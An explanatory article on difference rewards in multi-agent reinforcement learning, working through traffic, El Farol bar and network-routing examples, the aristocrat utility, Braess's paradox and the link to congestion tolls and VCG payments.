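# Difference rewards: giving each agent credit for its own contribution to a shared goal

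## Why individual rewards and the common goal come apart, and what a difference reward is

A difference reward is a training signal for systems in which many agents learn at the same time and share one goal. Each agent's reward is the score of the whole system minus the score the system would have had without that agent's action. The idea dates from the late 1990s, and researchers have since tried it on crowding games, road and air traffic, teams of robots and groups of language models.

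In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and picks actions, such as a network router, a robot or a simulated driver. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick them. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward after it acts, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that brought more reward. A designer with a thousand agents has a thousand rewards to write, but cares about a property of all the agents together, such as the total delay on a road network or the area that a team of robots has mapped. The system objective, written G, is the function that scores this joint behaviour. Some papers call it the global reward, the world utility or the system utility. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single score for all agents may be trivial to write down even where individual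 rewards are hard to define.

There are two simple ways to reward each agent. A local reward depends only on that agent's own results. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) gives the example of agents that carry waste to a bin, where each agent's local reward is the number of items it brought. An agent can learn quickly from such a reward, but the reward doesn't discourage it from getting in the others' way. A team reward gives every agent the full value of G. No agent then gains by lowering G, but each agent's reward also depends on what all the others do. If one waste collector starts doing less, the others' rewards drop too, and their learning algorithms start to change behaviour that was fine.

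The weakness of the team reward is a problem of credit assignment. In reinforcement learning, even a single agent faces a temporal version of this problem. For example, a chess program receives one result after forty moves, and the learning algorithm has to divide the credit among those moves. Structural credit assignment is the problem of determining which agent deserves credit for a joint result. A system can have both problems, and difference rewards address the structural one.

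### Four drivers and two roads

Four drivers cross a town every morning, and each chooses between two roads. On the narrow road, the delay in minutes equals the number of cars on it. On the wide road, the delay is 4.5 minutes however many cars use it. G is minus the drivers' total delay, so a higher G means less delay.

If each driver's local reward is minus their own delay, every driver takes the narrow road whatever the others do, because it never takes longer than 4 minutes, even with everybody on it. Their total delay is then 16 minutes. With two cars on each road, it would be 13.

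| Cars on the narrow road | Total delay of all four (minutes) | Own delay of the last car to join | Difference cost of that car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | – | – |
| 1 | 14.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 7 |

The third car is the first to increase the total travel time. Its driver saves a minute and a half by leaving the wide road but delays the two drivers already on the narrow road by a minute each, a net increase of half a minute. The fourth driver saves half a minute and delays three others by a minute each.

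G here is exactly the sum of the four local rewards, so they leave out no part of it. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, use rush-hour traffic to make this point. When G is the sum of the drivers' own rewards, any change that helps every driver also raises G, yet the traffic still jams because each driver chooses only for one car. In the four-driver town, cutting the total from 16 minutes to 13 costs the two drivers who switch to the wide road half a minute each, while the other two gain two minutes each.

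### Subtracting the system without the agent

What the third driver's local reward lacks is the delay that falls on other people. The difference reward puts it in. Write z for the joint action of all agents, zᵢ for agent i's part of it and z₋ᵢ for everybody else's. Let cᵢ be a default action, a fixed action that stands in for the agent's own in the comparison and is often simply "absent". Then

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)

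where z₋ᵢ + cᵢ is the joint action in which agent i plays the default and all the others do what they actually did.

Here the default is for the driver to be absent. When k cars use the narrow road, each takes k minutes, for a total of k² minutes. Without one of those drivers, the total would be (k − 1)². The time spent on the wide road is the same in both cases and cancels, so the driver's difference reward is −(k² − (k − 1)²) = −(2k − 1). This is −1 for the first car, −3 for the second, −5 for the third and −7 for the fourth. A driver on the wide road has a difference reward of −4.5, because removing that driver would save 4.5 minutes and change nothing for anyone else. The narrow road therefore gives a higher reward to the first and second cars, but not to the third. Exactly two drivers take it, and G reaches its best value even though each driver still considers only a private reward.

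The 2k − 1 minutes are the driver's own delay of k minutes plus one extra minute for each of the k − 1 other cars on the road. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, note the similarity to the tolls economists have proposed for congested roads.

Difference rewards need not add up to G. At the best split, the four difference costs are 3, 3, 4.5 and 4.5, which add up to 15, but the drivers lose only 13 minutes in total. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example with three agents who together produce 14 units, partly through bonuses for working together. Their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15 because more than one agent gets credit for the same bonus. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every possible subgroup of the other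 agents. The Shapley values do add up to 14 (about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67), but with n agents each value takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ comparisons, while a difference reward takes one. The surplus does no harm when an agent only has to choose between its own actions, because it only needs to know which action gives the higher reward.

The construction comes from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. In a 1999 report, they used the term "collective intelligence" for a large system of learning agents with a given G and little or no central control, and posed its design as an inverse problem. They started from the desired behaviour of the whole and asked which rewards for the parts would produce it, whereas most sciences that study such systems start from the behaviour of the parts and derive that of the whole. They proposed the "wonderful life utility", named after the Frank Capra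 film in which a man sees what his town would have been like had he never lived. Tumer and Agogino (2002) list packet routing in data networks, a crowding game about a bar and data downloads from a constellation of satellites among its applications. Game theorists had meanwhile been studying the same quantity as an agent's marginal contribution to welfare. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as equivalent.

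### Why a gain for the agent is a gain for the system

A reward is aligned with G when every change of action that raises the agent's reward, with the other agents' actions held fixed, also raises G, and every change that lowers the one lowers the other. Wolpert and Tumer called the property factoredness. In symbols, a reward gᵢ is aligned if, for any two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does,

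sign[gᵢ(z′) − gᵢ(z)] = sign[G(z′) − G(z)].

The local reward fails this test at the third car: the driver's delay falls from 4.5 to 3 while the total rises. The difference reward always passes, and the proof takes two lines. Let agent i switch from zᵢ to zᵢ′ while the others stay put, so that z₋ᵢ is the same before and after. Then

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)] − [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ)]
= G(z′) − G(z).

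The subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action, so when the agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as G. This argument is not specific to roads or to the default the designer picked, and the subtracted term need not be a value of G. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams whose members act in turn, gives the same proof for any baseline that depends only on the actions of the members who went before. According to Wolpert and Tumer, a reward is aligned exactly when it can be written as a function that increases with G and otherwise depends only on things outside the agent's control.

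Alignment is a guarantee only about G, not about other agents' rewards. When a second car joins the narrow road, G improves by a minute and a half, but the difference cost of the driver already there rises from 1 to 3. Wolpert and Tumer state explicitly that one agent's gain can have arbitrarily bad effects on others' rewards, as long as the system as a whole improves.

The subtracted term needs more care in systems that run through time. A driver who takes the narrow road at 8:00 may push another driver into a side street at 8:15. If the comparison removes the first car but leaves the other in the side street, the subtracted term still depends on the agent's action, and the proof no longer holds. Wolpert and Tumer solve this by resetting everything the agent's action influenced, including its later effects on other agents, to a fixed value. The resulting history is fictional and need not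 obey the laws of the system. They count this as an advantage, because the subtracted term can be computed from the recorded history and G alone, without a model of how events would otherwise have unfolded.

### Where the learners end up

Once each agent has its own reward, the agents are playing a game in the game-theoretic sense. A Nash equilibrium of the game is a joint choice from which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. A game is an exact potential game if there is a single function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone switches actions. The last line of the proof above shows that difference rewards satisfy this definition, with G as the potential. Garrido-Merchán states this result as a proposition and adds that the game has the same pure equilibria (those without randomised choices) as the game in which every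 agent receives the team reward.

Every maximum of G is therefore a Nash equilibrium. At a maximum, no agent can raise G by switching, so no agent can raise its own reward that way. This is why the method attracts engineers who start from a known objective. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015), for example, lists the wonderful life utility among the rules for deriving each device's payoff from a goal for the whole network.

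Because G is a potential, the agents also reach an equilibrium if they switch actions one at a time, and only when switching raises their own difference reward. Every such switch raises G, and G cannot rise forever with finitely many joint actions, so the switching stops at an equilibrium. For example, suppose all four cars start on the narrow road. Each driver has a difference cost of 7 there and 4.5 on the other road, so one leaves. The difference cost for the remaining three is 5, so another leaves. It is then 3 for the two still on the narrow road, and nobody moves.

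It matters that the drivers switch one at a time. If all four respond to the same crowded morning, they all go to the wide road, find the narrow one empty and all come back. Piliouras and colleagues prove something similar for congestion games with very large populations. When agents respond strongly to the delays they experience, standard learning rules can fail to settle, and the average delay over time can exceed the optimum by a factor of 2ᵖ, where p is the degree of the polynomial that turns traffic into delay. Their agents minimise their own delay and receive no difference reward, but those games also have a potential, with a single well-behaved minimum. A potential alone therefore does not protect against steps that are too large.

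Nor does every equilibrium have to be a good one. In the four-driver town every pure equilibrium has two cars on each road, which is the best possible outcome, but the town is a kind case. Garrido-Merchán gives a small game with two agents and two actions each, whose potential takes these values:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 3 | −1 |

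If the table's entries are values of G, the best outcome is 3. When the agents are at the outcome worth 2, G falls to −1 if agent 1 alone switches and to 0 if agent 2 alone switches. Both have to switch together to reach 3, and no reward that compares one agent's actions with the others held fixed will lead them there. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, describes the equilibria of an aligned system as the points where G is at a maximum along each agent's own axis, which need not be maxima along the diagonals. Tasks that no agent can do alone are an extreme case of this problem, and they led to the extension called D++.

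How much this matters in practice depends on whether learning agents stop at the poor equilibria. Piliouras and colleagues show that some of these equilibria are harmless. In several textbook congestion games, the equilibria behind the worst theoretical guarantees are unstable, and gradually learning agents move away from them. The equilibrium with value 2 in the table is stable, because any agent that deviates alone does worse. Agents that start near it will stay there, so the starting point alone determines whether they end up at 2 or 3.

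### Why the team reward is hard to learn from

Almost everything said about alignment and equilibria also holds for the team reward. A reward equal to G is aligned with G by definition, and it leads to the same pure equilibria as the difference reward. These properties therefore don't explain why a difference reward subtracts anything from G.

The answer lies in what an agent can learn from the rewards it receives. Wolpert and Tumer define the learnability of a reward U, for agent i at the joint action z, as a ratio of two averages:

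- above the line, the average size of the change in U when agent i switches to some other action and everybody else stays put;
- below the line, the average size of the change in U when agent i stays put and everybody else switches.

The upper average is the signal, and the lower average is the noise. The alignment proof shows that a switch by agent i changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount, so both rewards have the same signal. Any advantage of the difference reward must therefore come from lower noise.

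With four drivers, the difference reward has hardly any advantage over the team reward. Suppose the other three toss a coin each morning to choose their road. The narrow road is then better for G by half a minute on average. A driver who tries both roads and compares the average rewards needs about 54 mornings on each road under the team reward, and 48 under the difference reward, before the standard error of the comparison falls to a quarter of a minute.

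If a city has 100 such pairs of roads, with four drivers at each pair, and G is minus the total delay of all 400 drivers, the choices of the 396 drivers at the other pairs make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 13 minutes. One driver's choice of road still makes a difference of half a minute, and the driver now needs about 5,600 mornings on each road to detect it from the team reward. With the difference reward, the driver still needs only 48, because the delays at the other 99 pairs appear in both G(z) and G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ) and cancel. Wolpert and Tumer prove that, in general, if G is the sum of a part that the agent can affect and a part that it cannot, the second part cancels out of the difference reward.

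In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer compare the team reward to stock options. Options align an employee's interest with the company's, but they tend to work better in small companies, where employees can see some effect of their own work on the share price, than in large ones, where they cannot.

Difference rewards help only when agents have to estimate the payoffs of their actions from a limited number of noisy trials, as reinforcement learners normally do. Piliouras and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent when each agent's payoffs differ only by a term that the agent cannot influence. The team-reward game and the difference-reward game are equivalent in this sense. Agents that received the exact expected payoff of each of their actions would therefore follow the same learning path in both games, at least under the idealised continuous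 learning rules for which the equivalence holds.

Team rewards also have a practical drawback, because someone has to compute G and send it to every agent. *Joint Cell Selection and Resource Allocation Games with Backhaul Constraints* (2025) uses the objective of a whole mobile network as each player's payoff. Every player then needs the signal strengths between users and access points, the current choices of all the other players and the free capacity of the links behind the access points, so the game has to run inside the network, where that information is available. A difference reward can require less information when G is a sum of local terms, because the terms that the agent doesn't affect cancel out in the subtraction. In the city of 400 drivers, a count of the cars at one pair of roads is enough. When G is not such a sum, the difference reward takes more computation than the team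 reward, because it requires a second evaluation of G for every agent.

A designer generally cannot remove the noise altogether. A noise-free reward depends only on the agent's own action, and Wolpert and Tumer give a small case in which no such reward can be aligned with G. Two agents each choose a positive or negative number, and G is the product. Raising one's own number raises G if the other number is positive and lowers it if the other is negative, so a reward that ignores the other agent will favor the wrong change half the time. The difference reward stays aligned and removes as much noise as the problem and the choice of default action allow. In the product game with zero as the default, it removes none. Setting either number to zero makes G zero, so subtracting that value leaves the difference reward equal to G.

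## The bar problem: spreading a crowd over the week

Wolpert and Tumer studied the choice of default action in a game from economics about a crowded bar. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to a bar, modelled on El Farol in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. The people cannot consult one another, and past attendance is their only information. A forecast that everybody shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect a quiet night, they all go. Arthur gave each simulated person a set of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", and each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, although attendance kept changing from week to week.

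When the bar's capacity is half the population, the game becomes what physicists call the minority game. Researchers still use the bar problem. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) gives the agents incomplete information, and *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) has language models play the game.

### Seven nights and 168 agents

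Arthur wanted to know how people with limited reasoning would behave. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, asked instead which rewards would lead simple learners to use the bar well. In their version every agent attends on exactly one of seven nights each week. If xₖ agents come on night k, the system objective for that week is

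G = φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φ₇(x₇), with φₖ(x) = αₖ · x · e^(−x/c).

The function φ is the total enjoyment on one night. It rises until attendance reaches c and then falls, since an empty bar is dull and a packed one unpleasant. The weight αₖ sets how much night k matters. In the main experiments c was 6 and there were 168 agents, four times the 42 needed to put six on each of the seven nights.

When all nights have weight 1, the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. This gives a G of 13.24, whereas an even spread of 24 agents a night gives 3.08. G is total enjoyment and has no term for fairness, so the best arrangement can leave the 132 agents on the crowded night with almost no enjoyment.

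The local reward in this experiment was an equal share of the night's enjoyment, φ(x)/x, which equals e^(−x/c) when the weight is 1. It falls with every extra visitor, so agents move to the emptiest night until all nights are equally overcrowded. Wolpert and colleagues also tried a version in which one night had weight 7 and the other six had weight 0. Any share of the good night is then better than the zero reward on other nights, so every agent has a reason to attend it. Six visitors would produce a G of 15.45, but if all 168 come, G is practically zero. In both versions the local rewards add up exactly to G, as they did for the four drivers.

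For the difference reward, the default action was to be absent. An agent on a night with x visitors then receives

D = φ(x) − φ(x − 1).

When the agents are spread evenly at 24 a night, an agent's difference reward is −0.058 if it stays and −0.052 if it moves to another night. Moving is slightly better because a night with 24 agents is already so overcrowded that a 25th would do less harm than the 24th does. The same move never raises an agent's local reward, because the agent would share its new night with more people. Under the difference reward, one night can therefore fill up while the others empty.

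Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each of the seven nights. After each week, it moved the estimate for the night it had attended a step towards the reward it had received. It then picked a night for the next week at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(estimate/temperature). The picks are almost uniform at a high temperature and increasingly favour the night with the highest estimate as the temperature falls. The temperature fell over time, and the learning settings were the same for all three rewards. The experimenters averaged the learning curves over 50 runs.

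| Reward | G at week 2,000 in a typical run, equal weights | Weeks to converge, equal weights | Weeks to converge, one good night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3.25 | G got worse over time | G got worse over time |
| Team | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Difference | 13.05 | under 220 | about 250 |

The team reward eventually reached the optimum, as its alignment with G would suggest, but it was much slower than the difference reward. With equal weights it took more than thirty times as long, and with one good night about five times as long. Wolpert and colleagues attribute the delay to noise from the other 167 agents, and estimate that the difference reward's learnability is about eleven times that of the team reward.

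They then varied the number of agents in the version with one good night and compared the results after 2,000 weeks. The team reward worked well in small groups but worse in larger ones. Group size barely affected the difference reward, and the local reward did badly at every size.

In later papers, Wolpert and Tumer say that the difference reward outperforms the team reward by up to orders of magnitude. In the experiment with 168 agents, that description fits the learning time better than the score at week 2,000, when the difference reward scored about twice as high as the team reward.

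### Absent, always Tuesday, or a seventh of every night

The 1999 experiments used "absent" as the default without testing whether another would be better. Many others are possible, such as a fixed night, all seven nights at once, or one seventh of a visit on each night. No agent could actually do the last two, but they can still serve as defaults because the formula for G gives a value for them.

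Suppose there are 60 agents, c is 3 and all weights are 1. One agent is choosing between Monday, when two others are coming, and Tuesday, when five others are. Of the remaining 52, ten come on each of three nights and eleven on each of the last two. If the agent goes on Monday and the default is "absent", then

D = φ(3) − φ(2) = 1.104 − 1.027 = 0.077.

If the default is "always Tuesday", the comparison moves the agent to Tuesday instead of removing it, and

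D = [φ(3) + φ(5)] − [φ(2) + φ(6)] = 2.048 − 1.839 = 0.209.

The same calculation for both nights and four defaults gives these values:

| Default action | D for going on Monday | D for going on Tuesday | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.077 | −0.132 | 0.209 |
| Always Tuesday | 0.209 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Every night | 0.482 | 0.273 | 0.209 |
| One seventh of each night | 0.127 | −0.082 | 0.209 |

The gap is the same in every row and equals how much higher G is when the agent goes on Monday. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Reinforcement Learning in Distributed Domains*, carry out this cancellation for any two nights, any attendance and any default. It works as long as the default stays the same whichever night the agent picks and the pick doesn't change what the others do that week.

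The defaults differ in how much noise they leave in the reward. With "absent", the reward depends on other agents only through the attendance on the chosen night. With "every night", the agent is present on the chosen night in both terms of the subtraction, so that night cancels. The reward then depends on the effect the agent would have had on the other six nights, and it fluctuates with the crowds on all six. The agent has to detect the same gap of 0.209 in a noisier reward.

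A default of one seventh of a visit to each night subtracts roughly the average effect of a visit that week, so the reward measures whether the chosen night was better or worse than a typical choice. If the crowd shifts so that an extra visitor does less harm on every night, the reward for every choice rises under the "absent" default, but much of this shared change cancels under the one-seventh default.

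### The aristocrat utility

The average default is an approximation to a reward that Wolpert and Tumer derived in 2001 and named the aristocrat utility:

AUᵢ(z) = G(z) − E[G(zᵢ′, z₋ᵢ)].

Here the other agents' actions z₋ᵢ stay fixed, and E is the average over the actions zᵢ′ that agent i might have taken, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, if the agent is equally likely to pick any of the seven nights, the aristocrat utility of going on Monday is 0.135. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so the reward is aligned as long as the probabilities stay fixed. Wolpert and Tumer show that, under approximations they regard as usually harmless, aristocrat utility has the least noise of all rewards of the form G minus a term outside the agent's control.

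This reward is awkward to compute because its weights are the agent's own action probabilities, which change as the agent learns from the reward. Wolpert and Tumer avoid this by fixing a default in advance and evaluating G once at the average action, instead of averaging G over all the actions. This shortcut, which physicists call a mean-field approximation, is exact only if the average value of G equals the value of G at the average action. In the bar example it gives 0.127 instead of 0.135.

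Wolpert and Tumer simplified further in the experiments in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. They gave every agent the same default, based on the assumption that all seven actions were equally likely. This was true in the opening weeks, when the agents picked at random to collect their first data. Wolpert and Tumer expected the assumption to be less accurate later, once agents had specialised in particular nights.

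### What the 2001 experiments measured

The first comparison used the bar with 60 agents and c = 3. Under the formula for G, the best possible score is 6.62 a week and an even spread scores 3.45. The learners were similar to the 1999 ones, except that the temperature stayed constant and recent rewards counted for more than old ones. Wolpert and Tumer averaged 100 runs of 500 weeks. Agents trained with the average default quickly reached the optimum, and those trained with "absent" came fairly close. Agents trained with "every night" or the team reward did poorly. All four rewards are aligned with G, so alignment cannot explain the difference in results.

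The experimenters next had each agent attend two to six nights a week by picking one of seven fixed patterns, such as "Monday to Wednesday". They raised c along with the number of nights to keep the crowding comparable. The average default did well throughout, and "absent" did slightly worse as the number of nights rose. "Every night" did poorly when agents went out once or twice a week, but at six nights it matched the average default. With six nights, the average default counts six sevenths of a visit on each night, which is close to the full visit counted by "every night".

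The same pattern appeared when Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2003), in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, simulated 100 people who each choose three of four music formats and gain from agreeing with their neighbours. A default of "no format" did worse than "all four formats", which is closer to typical behaviour because everybody uses three of the four. Removing the agent altogether isn't always the best default for learning, even though it is the most natural one and the closest to economists' marginal contribution.

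A test with up to about 300 agents confirmed that the team reward, though adequate in small groups, did worse as they grew. Performance declined much less with all the difference rewards, although how much less depended on the default. Wolpert and Tumer also checked whether poor learning settings explained the team reward's results. They varied the temperature and compared each reward at its best setting, which was about ten times higher for the team reward than for the others, and the team reward still did worse. The average default worked over the widest range of temperatures, and "absent" over a narrower one.

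The average default requires an agent to know the attendance on all seven nights, as the team reward does, whereas "absent" requires only the attendance on the nights the agent went out. The difference matters little in a bar, but on a large network it could determine which default is practical.

### A game without memory

The bar problem is useful for studying structural credit assignment in isolation. Only the agents' own estimates carry over from one week to the next, and each week's rewards arrive at the end of that week, so there is no temporal credit to divide. The optimum is known, and D can be computed exactly from a head count. If two groups of identical learners end up with different scores, the rewards must be the cause. Commuters choosing a departure time face a similar problem, since each time slot has limited room.

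These conveniences also limit the evidence. An agent in the bar problem affects the others only through their rewards and never restricts what they can do. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a version in which each "leader" had two "followers" who had to attend on whatever night the leader picked. The alignment proof fails here if only the leader's action is reset, as with the driver pushed into a side street. The experimenters designed a G to exploit this flaw, and leaders that maximised their own difference reward pushed G to its minimum.

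The remedy was to treat a leader and its followers as one unit and reset all three together. An algorithm formed these groups automatically by comparing attendance records and grouping agents whose picks were correlated. In the worst-case game it did this at week 500, and G jumped to its best value. However, the followers copied their leader perfectly, which made the correlations as easy to find as possible.

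Difference rewards are harder to compute when an agent's actions affect the system over many time steps. To find what would have happened without an agent's first action, a designer may have to rerun the whole system once for every agent. In *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, Wolpert and Lawson (2001) tested less computationally demanding ways to get the subtracted term from the recorded history, in simulations with 50 agents. Some of the resulting rewards were not exactly aligned with G but had much less noise, and these consistently did better than the aligned ones.

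## Routing on a network: Braess's paradox and tolls

In the bar problem, an agent's choice changes the crowd on one night, but a driver crossing a city shares each road on the route with different people, so one change of route can slow traffic in several places. As a result, a new road can lengthen everyone's journey even though nobody has to use it. This is Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in the late 1960s.

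Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, illustrate the paradox with six travellers who go from town S to town D. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes 10x minutes when x cars use it, and continues on a wide road, which takes 50 + x minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. With three travellers on each route, every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

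A short link then opens from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. Driving along it takes 10 + x minutes. A trip now takes someone travelling alone 31 minutes instead of 61, because the link lets them avoid both wide roads.

With six travellers, the new link lengthens every journey. If one northern traveller takes it, that traveller's journey takes 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes, down from 83. But this adds a fourth car to the southern narrow road, which delays the three people already there by ten minutes each. Their journeys now take 93 minutes, and any one of them can cut that to 92 by taking the link too. Once one of them does, every journey takes 92 minutes and nobody can shorten theirs by switching alone.

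| Cars on the new link | Northern route | Southern route | Via the new link | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 minutes (3 cars) | 83 minutes (3 cars) | – | 498 |
| 1 | 82 minutes (2 cars) | 93 minutes (3 cars) | 81 minutes (1 car) | 524 |
| 2 | 92 minutes (2 cars) | 92 minutes (2 cars) | 92 minutes (2 cars) | 552 |

Difference rewards reverse the first traveller's decision. Without that traveller, the two others on the northern route would take 72 minutes each and the three on the southern route 83, for a total of 393. The traveller's difference cost is therefore 498 − 393 = 105 on the northern route, 524 − 393 = 131 on the new link, and 127 on the southern route. The traveller stays on the northern route, and by symmetry the other five keep their routes too.

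The same reward also gets travellers out of the bad equilibrium. When everybody's journey takes 92 minutes, a traveller on the new link has a difference cost of 153, which would fall to 125 on either old route. After one traveller leaves the link, the other has a difference cost of 131 for staying and 105 for switching, and so leaves too. The even split is the only equilibrium under difference rewards in this network, and it is also the best outcome for the group.

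### Packets instead of cars

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks of five to eighteen routers. Each router had one agent per destination, which chose the next router for packets going there. G was minus the total cost of routing all packets. Packets entered in waves, and each wave arrived before the next set off. The cost of passing through a router depended on its average recent load, since real routers take time to clear a queue.

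The baseline was an ideal version of shortest-path routing, a common method in real networks. Each router sends its packets down whichever path is best for those packets. Real routers have to use outdated estimates of the load elsewhere, but Wolpert and Tumer gave the baseline the exact loads of all routers, so any weakness came from the selfish objective and not from poor information.

The learning agents had less information and a different reward. A packet's next step determines which routers handle it later, so Wolpert and Tumer reset those later decisions too, by removing all traffic to the agent's destination. The reward was the cost the wave would have had without that traffic, minus the wave's actual total cost. Each router can compute its own part of this difference and pass it on, much as routers already pass on path updates.

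For each link it could choose, an agent found in its records the past load most similar to the one that choice would produce. It assumed the reward would be the same as it was for that past load, and picked the link with the highest predicted reward. The first records came from a period when traffic was routed by the shortest-path method.

The experiments covered four kinds of network, each with and without extra links. "Hex" is the six-traveller network. "Bootes" has two sources and one destination, and "butterfly" has three sources and two destinations. "Ray" has two sources, two destinations and many more routers with a choice of path. The table gives the average cost per packet for some of the settings. Loads are the amounts of traffic from each source.

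| Network and loads | Shortest path, without extra links | Shortest path, with extra links | Learned, without extra links | Learned, with extra links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes (2, 1) | 8.07 | 10.40 | 8.07 | 7.88 |
| Hex (4) | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Butterfly (3, 2, 1) | 81.8 | 99.5 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Ray (2, 2) | 143.6 | 124.4 | 143.7 | 126.9 |
| Ray (4, 4) | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |
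| Ray (6, 6) | 186.7 | 205.1 | 187.4 | 191.6 |

Wolpert and Tumer reported results for 26 combinations of network, cost function and load. Under shortest-path routing, the extra links raised the average cost in 18 of them, by up to 31%. Under the learned method, they raised it in five, by 0.6% to 7.5%. In light traffic, where the extra links are useful, both methods used them. *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox* (Tumer and Wolpert, 2000), an earlier and shorter paper, describes a learned solution for the hex network that doesn't use the new link.

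The 2002 paper's main result is that shortest-path routing led to costs up to 32% higher than the learned method did. This figure matches the Bootes network with loads of 2 and 1, where the cost was 10.40 with shortest-path routing and 7.88 with the learned method. The gap was larger with loads of 1 and 1, where the costs were 8.35 and 5.93, a 41% difference.

These gaps are good evidence for alignment but little evidence for the value of the subtraction. In the Bootes and hex networks, all packets go to the same destination. Removing the traffic to that destination leaves an empty network with a cost of zero, so the difference reward equals the total for the wave, which is the team reward. The subtraction removed something only in the butterfly and ray networks, where the largest gap was 23%. The experiments didn't include a separate comparison with a team reward, so we can't tell how much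 of even that gap comes from lower noise.

The learned agents also had help in the main experiments, where a version with full knowledge of the loads made about half of the decisions. This version stood in for a better learning algorithm with some exploration. Without this help, the learned agents did about as well as the baseline on the hex network and worse on the ray network. They needed very little help on the other two networks. The method worked where few routers had a choice, but a simple learner could not handle a larger network on its own.

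Another limit is that the reward ignores how packets sent now raise the average load at a router, and so the cost for later waves. Leaving this effect out let agents receive the reward right after each wave. Wolpert and Tumer prove that minimising the cost of the current traffic in each wave does not always minimise the cost over the long run. Even the version with full knowledge has this weakness.

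### The toll inside the difference reward

The difference costs of 105 and 131 in the six-traveller network are each the traveller's own journey time plus the total delay they cause other people. On the old route, the traveller spends 83 minutes and delays two others by 11 minutes each (ten on the narrow road and one on the wide road), so the difference cost is 83 + 22 = 105. On the route through the new link, the traveller spends 81 minutes and delays five others by ten minutes each (two on the first narrow road and three on the second), so the difference cost is 81 + 50 = 131.

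This holds whenever G is minus the sum of everybody's travel times and the default is to be absent. Write Tⱼ(z) for traveller j's time when everybody makes their trip, and Tⱼ(z₋ᵢ) for the time when traveller i stays at home and the others keep to their routes. Subtracting one total from the other gives

Dᵢ(z) = −Tᵢ(z) − Σ [Tⱼ(z) − Tⱼ(z₋ᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all travellers except i. The first term is the traveller's own time, and the sum is the delay the traveller imposes on the others. On a single road with x cars and a travel time of c(x), the same calculation is

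x·c(x) − (x − 1)·c(x − 1) = c(x) + (x − 1)·[c(x) − c(x − 1)].

The last part is the toll that the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920, now called a Pigouvian tax, a marginal-cost toll or a congestion price. When there are very many cars, each with a tiny effect, the toll becomes x·c′(x), the number of cars times the delay one more car adds to each. A selfish driver who pays this toll therefore faces the same choice as a programmed agent with a difference reward.

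In economics, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which includes a related payment, allocates something when only the participants know how much it is worth to them. Everyone reports a value, and an organiser picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays for the loss their presence causes the others, so nobody can gain by misreporting.

*Maximizing social welfare in congestion games via redistribution* (Naroditskiy and Steinberg, 2015) applies the mechanism to congested roads. Suppose Ann and Bob each value a trip at 100 and Cara values it at 5. The congestion cost per car is 0 with one car on the road, 2 with two and 4 with three. The total value is highest when only Ann and Bob travel. Under a difference reward, Ann's toll would be 2, the congestion cost she adds to Bob's trip. But if Ann were absent, the organiser would let Cara travel with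 Bob, and the two would get 98 + 3 = 101 in total. With Ann present, Bob gets 98 and Cara gets nothing, so Ann's VCG payment is 101 − 98 = 3.

The two charges differ because VCG finds a new best allocation for the people who remain, while a difference reward keeps their actions fixed. As a result, the VCG payment is never lower than the delay imposed on others. Naroditskiy and Steinberg prove that on a single road, the relative gap between VCG payments and congestion prices approaches zero as the best level of traffic rises, if delay does not grow exponentially with traffic. For road networks, they need additional assumptions that limit how much one driver's absence changes the best traffic pattern.

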